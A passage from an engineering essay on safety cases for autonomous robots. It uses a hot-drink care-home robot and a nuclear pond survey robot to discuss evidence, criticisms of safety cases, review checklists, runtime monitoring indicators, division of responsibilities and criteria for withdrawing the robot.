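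The numbers are weaker than they look, too. After 1,000 correct placements, the robot could still misplace up to 3 cups in 1,000. After 300 drops, up to 1 lid in 100 could still come off. If the two are independent and every misplaced cup falls, the tests allow

3/1,000 × 1/100 × 58,400 drinks a year ≈ 1.8 spills a year

If each of these spills causes a scald, this is nearly 18 times the limit in H1. About 17,500 correct placements would bring the bound down to one in ten years, but that would leave none of the allowance for spills in the corridor. A test rig that places two cups a minute could do this in six days. The makers would have to vary the tables, cups and lighting, or the results would mostly apply to a single setup.

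### A robot in a nuclear storage pond

Published safety cases for autonomous robots are rare, and companies seldom release their own. In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) describe an example they wrote for a hypothetical floating robot that surveys a pond more than 10 m deep, where spent reactor fuel is stored. Britain's nuclear regulator and Sellafield Ltd, which runs the country's largest nuclear site, commented on the case.

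The safety case's top claim is that the robot is adequately safe to map the pond without an operator intervening. The supporting argument covers why a robot was chosen over other options, the hazards, the safety requirements and how the design meets them, the management system, and the use of recognised good practice. The case divides hazards into nuclear, conventional, physical and cyber security. Anderson and Dennis then work out two ways of protecting against collisions.

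One safeguard is a set of "cat's whiskers" around the robot. When a whisker touches something, the whisker trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. This guard is crude, because a robot without power cannot steer away, but it is simple enough for engineers to make strong claims about it. Anderson and Dennis still want the robot to trigger it rarely, because frequent use wears out the parts and tempts operators to disable it.

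The alternative lets the robot avoid the obstacle. The robot detects obstacles with a neural network, which classifies camera images, and with a separate distance sensor. Either can trigger the avoidance. The safety claim relies only on the sensor, because Anderson and Dennis do not think such a claim is feasible for the neural network. A program with explicit rules then picks an evasive action. Engineers can verify these rules with model checking, which searches the states the program can reach for any that break a requirement. Anderson and Dennis knew of no tool that could check both the actual code and its timing, so they suggested a timer that stops the robot if it has not avoided the obstacle in time.

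*Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*, the core page of the published case, gives figures for both:

| | Whisker guard | Rule-based avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events without protection | Up to 4 a year | Up to 4 a year |
| Chance that the protection fails when needed | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Remaining accidents | 1 in 2,500 years | 1 in about 830 years |
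| Readiness | Usable now | Needs better software tools |

An accident would give a nearby worker less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, less than the average person in Britain receives in a year from all sources. The figures themselves are more open to doubt. According to the case, 1 in 10,000 would be difficult to achieve even with four switches of the highest grade. The four dangerous events include propeller splashes as well as collisions, and a whisker that touches the wall may act too late to prevent a splash. The claimed failure rate for the rule-based program is based on the quality of its development process, not on any record of failures.

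A presentation by RAIN (2022), the research programme behind the case, raises a simpler possibility. A collision may not need a safety function if a calculation shows that the robot moves too gently to damage the pond, and if damage to the pond's contents creates no danger. This argument would work for the pond but fails in the care home, because a 19-joule collision that would not damage a wall may still knock a resident down.

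Much of the case is blank. It has placeholders such as "<nnn>" for the survey depth and the objects the robot can identify, and the benefits still lack detail. One document, *Evidence E1.2.2.1.9 Operating Methodology*, supports two claims and at least three arguments, one of which leaves the robot's task blank. An error in that document would weaken all of them. The list of assumptions, *Other O1.1 Assumptions*, states that this is "not a complete safety case" and leaves commissioning, recovery, maintenance and disposal to separate cases. The example is therefore useful for its structure, but not as evidence that a regulator would accept the finished argument.

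Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues (2024) also applied SACE to a system under development, a robotic glovebox that helps to process nuclear material. They review the experience in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*. A glovebox is sealed, so this robot, too, avoids most of the difficulties it would face in a corridor.

### What regulators want as evidence

In September 2024, representatives of six regulatory and assurance bodies spoke at a workshop in Manchester on the safety of autonomous robots. The discussions covered how people and robots interact, whether users can understand a robot's decisions, and the need for benchmarks, standards and assurance methods that suit these robots. Participants wanted evidence from a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world experiments.

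The hot-drinks branch would probably not satisfy them yet, because all its tests took place without residents. The makers could fix this safely by serving drinks at 40 °C for a month. If none of the month's roughly 4,800 deliveries spilled, the spill rate would be at most one in 1,600, or one every ten days. That limit is far too weak to support H1 by itself, but the trial would also show how often residents are asleep, take off the lid or grab the cup from the gripper, which no test rig can show.

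### Three criticisms of safety cases

The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. Hawkins (2025) summarises her objections in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias, and tends to collect evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. The bias gets worse if the author starts after the design is finished, when the company has already spent its money and wants a favourable answer.

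The hot-drinks branch shows how easily this happens. Its tests are all reasonable, and they all came out well because the makers chose to study full cups, fitted lids and tables, but not sleeping residents.

Hawkins does not think new notations or tools will solve this. In his method, authors stop after each level of the argument, ask what could make it false, and deal with the answers before going further. An independent reviewer then examines the result, and the authors keep monitoring and revising it while the robot is in service. Hawkins also wants authors to separate the argument about risk from the argument about confidence, because readers lose track of what prevents the harm when the two are mixed. For example, the claim that the cup keeps its lid on belongs in the risk argument, while the calibration of the test equipment belongs in the confidence argument.

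Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes defeaters central. Authors record each doubt and how they resolved it, and continue until they have good reason to believe that no further doubt would change the conclusion. They must also state the doubts that remain. This is an improvement, but authors who write their own defeaters may choose only those they can answer. Someone with no stake in the robot should therefore write some of the defeaters, and a carer will probably find D6 faster than an engineer.

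A second criticism is that paperwork can replace thought. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review said of the aircraft's safety case: "It was riddled with errors. It missed the key dangers." He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper care. Defenders can fairly take this as support for good safety cases, but requiring a safety case is not enough, because nobody in a large organisation stopped the flawed one.

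Anderson and Dennis explain that in the nuclear industry, developers of safety software must show good engineering throughout, and other people must independently check the finished software and its tests. Prescriptive standards also help, because when a standard requires a particular kind of brake, developers cannot use a clever argument to leave it out. British nuclear operators turn to established good practice first, and weigh costs against benefits only where that practice does not fit. The makers of the care-home robot should do the same, so that reviewers can check the routine items quickly and spend their time on the case of the sleeping resident.

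Researchers are building tools that draft claims, arguments and lists of evidence from a single top claim. These tools could make the paperwork problem worse if a maker uses them to produce hundreds of pages that nobody at the company has thought about, though a maker could also use them to find gaps in its argument.

The third criticism is the hardest to answer because very little research measures whether safety cases reduce accidents. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveyed two decades of work on reusable designs and arguments and found a lack of research on how these improve safety claims. Simple comparisons do not help much, because governments have usually introduced safety cases after a disaster, together with new inspectors and new equipment.

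A trial could test whether safety cases reduce common injuries. Suppose each home with an ordinary robot has an average of one scald every ten years, and a good safety case halves that rate. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a trial would need about 470 homes in each group for a year. If it measured deaths instead, and the safety case halved a rate of one death per 25,000 homes each year, each group would need about 1.2 million homes. Nobody will run a trial that large, so the belief that safety cases prevent rare disasters has to rest on weaker support, from investigations such as Haddon-Cave's and the reasoning behind the method.

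### How to review the case

A reviewer with limited time should begin with checks that are quick and could sink the whole case.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the top claim and its context | It names no place, no group of people or no limit on risk |
| 2. Visit the home at lunchtime with the description of the domain | The corridor contains things that the description leaves out |
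| 3. Write down five ways the robot could hurt someone, then open the hazard list | Two or more are missing |
| 4. Ask what changed in the design because of the safety case | Nothing did, or the authors started after the design was final |
| 5. Follow one hazard down to its tests, and one test up to its hazard | A requirement has no evidence, or a test supports no claim |
| 6. For each step, imagine that all the lower claims are true and the upper one is false | This is easy to imagine, as with a resident who takes the lid off her tea |
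| 7. Compare the test reports with the robot on sale | They name other software, brakes or cups |
| 8. Find every place where the argument multiplies two small numbers | Nobody has shown that the failures are independent |
| 9. Read the defeaters | The makers have closed all of them, or an outsider wrote none of them |
| 10. Ask who will notice when an assumption stops being true | No person, threshold or action goes with it |

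The order matters for check 3, because a reviewer who has already read the makers' list will tend to think of the same hazards.

Hawkins and colleagues require more independent design reviewers for riskier systems. Reviewers of a high-risk system may have to come from another organisation, while colleagues outside the design team may be enough for a low-risk one. For this robot, an outside engineer should lead the review of the whole case, with help from a care assistant and a nurse who has treated burns.

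The reviewer should be able to reject the safety case. If the maker pays her and the delivery date is fixed, she will feel pressure to soften a serious objection into a recommendation. The maker can reduce this pressure by agreeing beforehand to include her unresolved objections in the safety case, in her own words.

### Keeping the argument true in service

*Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* quotes the British nuclear regulator's definition, under which a safety case draws on past experience and sets expectations for how people should control hazards in future. But Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson write in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that current safety cases handle operational safety significantly less well than design.

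In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli used an example from aviation to propose that engineers connect data from the working system to particular claims and revise the argument when the data contradict a claim. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the early research did not explain how to define the monitors or how to respond when one detects a violation.

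Defeaters are a good place to start. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive monitors from the safety argument itself. They go through the claims, ask what could prove each one wrong in service, and choose something measurable that would reveal it. For the care-home robot this might give:

| What the safety case relies on | Indicator | Response |
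|---|---|---|
| Kitchen staff fit the lids | Share of cups that the clamp rejects | Above 1 in 100 in a week, retrain staff and inspect the lids |
| The tray sensor is accurate | Weekly comparison with a probe | If it reads more than 4 °C low, no hot drinks until repair |
| The list of residents is current | Days since a carer reviewed it | After seven days, the robot stops taking hot drinks |
| The brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s² | Deceleration in every hard stop | Below 2 m/s², lower the top speed and call for service |
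| Only 1 person in 20 stays in the robot's path | Share of people who do not step aside | Above 1 in 20, recalculate the rate of dangerous failures |

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, call indicators like these leading because they can reveal trouble before anyone gets hurt. Lagging indicators, such as injuries and near misses, measure the risk more directly but take longer to accumulate. Wagner and Carlan expect a vehicle to satisfy all its indicators when it enters service, though confidence in those results will be low because there is little data yet. They also warn companies against setting low initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

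Turning indicators into confidence is harder than it sounds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a form of logic that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual version, *r* good observations and *s* bad ones give

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

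If staff check 198 cups and all the lids fit, belief is 99% and uncertainty 1%. Suppose a new cook then starts, and 4 of the next 100 lids are loose. Belief falls only to 98%, because the earlier checks still count in full. The makers should either give checks less weight as they age or look at each week separately.

There are still few examples for robots that work near people. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) apply dynamic safety cases to collaborative robots. They use the standards for these machines to shape the safety case and look for indicators that engineers can draw from it. They describe practical applications as scarce.

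Sensors will also miss things that staff notice, such as a resident flinching or a carer catching a cup. A button on the robot that marks the last minute of its log would let staff report a near miss quickly. To estimate how many near misses go unreported, the home could have someone watch for a week. If the observer counts 12 near misses and staff reported three, the true number is probably about four times the reported one. A month without reports more likely means that staff have stopped pressing the button than that the corridor has become safe.

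Some changes should lead to a review even if every indicator looks normal, such as a new resident who walks the corridor at night, new flooring, tables with a different edge, a cheaper brand of cup or a rearranged lounge. The person who buys the cups has no reason to think about a safety case, so the home needs a short list on the office wall of things that nobody may change without phoning first.

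Updates can spread one mistake to every home at once. Besides dealing with the test evidence that a new planner makes obsolete, the makers have to consider how to release the planner. Suppose an update causes one extra spill per 1,000 drinks. It would cause 160 spills on the first day if the makers released it to 1,000 homes together. If they released it to only ten homes, it would cause about three spills in two days, and they could then withdraw it. But a fault that causes one spill in a million drinks would probably take years to appear in ten homes. Releasing updates in stages therefore protects residents from frequent faults but does very little to protect them from rare ones, for which the makers still need tests and analysis.

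### Who is responsible for what

Koopman (2025) points out that a safety case for an autonomous system is incomplete unless it covers who or what prevents misuse, and who or what deals with a departure from the intended environment. In a care home, three organisations could each assume that another is doing it. The maker designs the robot, an integrator installs it and adapts it to the building, and the care home operates it. A sensible division would be:

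| Organisation | Duties |
|---|---|
| Maker | Justify the design and supply the evidence; monitor the whole fleet; test updates; tell every home about a serious fault |
| Integrator | Survey the building; set the map and speed limits; test the robot on the home's own floors and tables; repeat this after building work |
| Care home | Decide which residents may have hot drinks; train staff, including temporary staff; report near misses and changes; keep people available to take over |

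Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* leaves the operator responsible for justifying a nuclear safety case, even when the operator uses shared guidance. That works because a nuclear operator employs engineers who can challenge a supplier. A care-home manager cannot judge whether a robot's neural network is good enough, so the maker has to justify more of the safety case. But the manager knows things the maker cannot find out, such as that a resident has begun to wander.

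The integrator's responsibilities are the least clear. If the integrator fits a larger tray, the robot may tip at a lower speed than the maker tested. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, someone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The three organisations should agree in the contract which modifications need the maker's approval.

Residents bear most of the risk but make none of these decisions. Hawkins and colleagues note that this is common with autonomous systems, and want developers to document and communicate why they accepted the risk. In this home, someone should tell residents and families in plain language that the robot may occasionally spill a drink, what its makers have done about that, and how to refuse the robot.

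### When to withdraw the robot

Before the robot arrives, the makers and the home should agree on what would justify withdrawing it, because once the home relies on it to deliver lunches, there will always be pressure to keep using it.

| Event | What stops | What must happen before it returns |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to stop for a person, whether or not it hits anyone | That robot, at once; the whole fleet if others may share the fault | The maker finds the cause and repeats the relevant trials |
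| A resident suffers a scald that needs treatment | Hot drinks in that home | An independent reviewer accepts the revised hot-drinks branch |
| Someone has bypassed the checker | That robot | The home deals with the reason for the bypass, such as constant needless stops |
| The robot stops recording its indicators | That robot | The maker restores the records and checks for missed events |
| The fleet has four or more dangerous failures in three months | The whole fleet | The makers revise the claim about the failure rate, or the robot |

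The last row follows from the target of one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots works a million hours in three months, so a fleet that just meets the target has one such failure on average. It would have four or more in only about one three-month period in 50. A single failure in the fleet is therefore compatible with the target, but the robot that failed should still stop until someone understands why. Wagner and Carlan also list grounding the fleet as a possible response when an indicator shows that a claim is false.

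Statistics will not settle every decision. Koopman suggests that people judge each automated-car crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. Families would probably judge a care-home robot the same way. If it puts hot tea beside a sleeping woman and she scalds herself, her family will take no comfort in the home still being within its limit of one scald in ten years.

Withdrawing the robot also requires staff to take over its work. If an assistant takes three minutes to carry a cup from the kitchen and walk back, delivering 160 drinks a day takes eight hours. A home that has cut those staff hours cannot easily switch the robot off, and its manager will be tempted to keep a suspect machine running until the weekend. The home should have a rota for a day without the robot and try it out once or twice a year while the robot is working properly.
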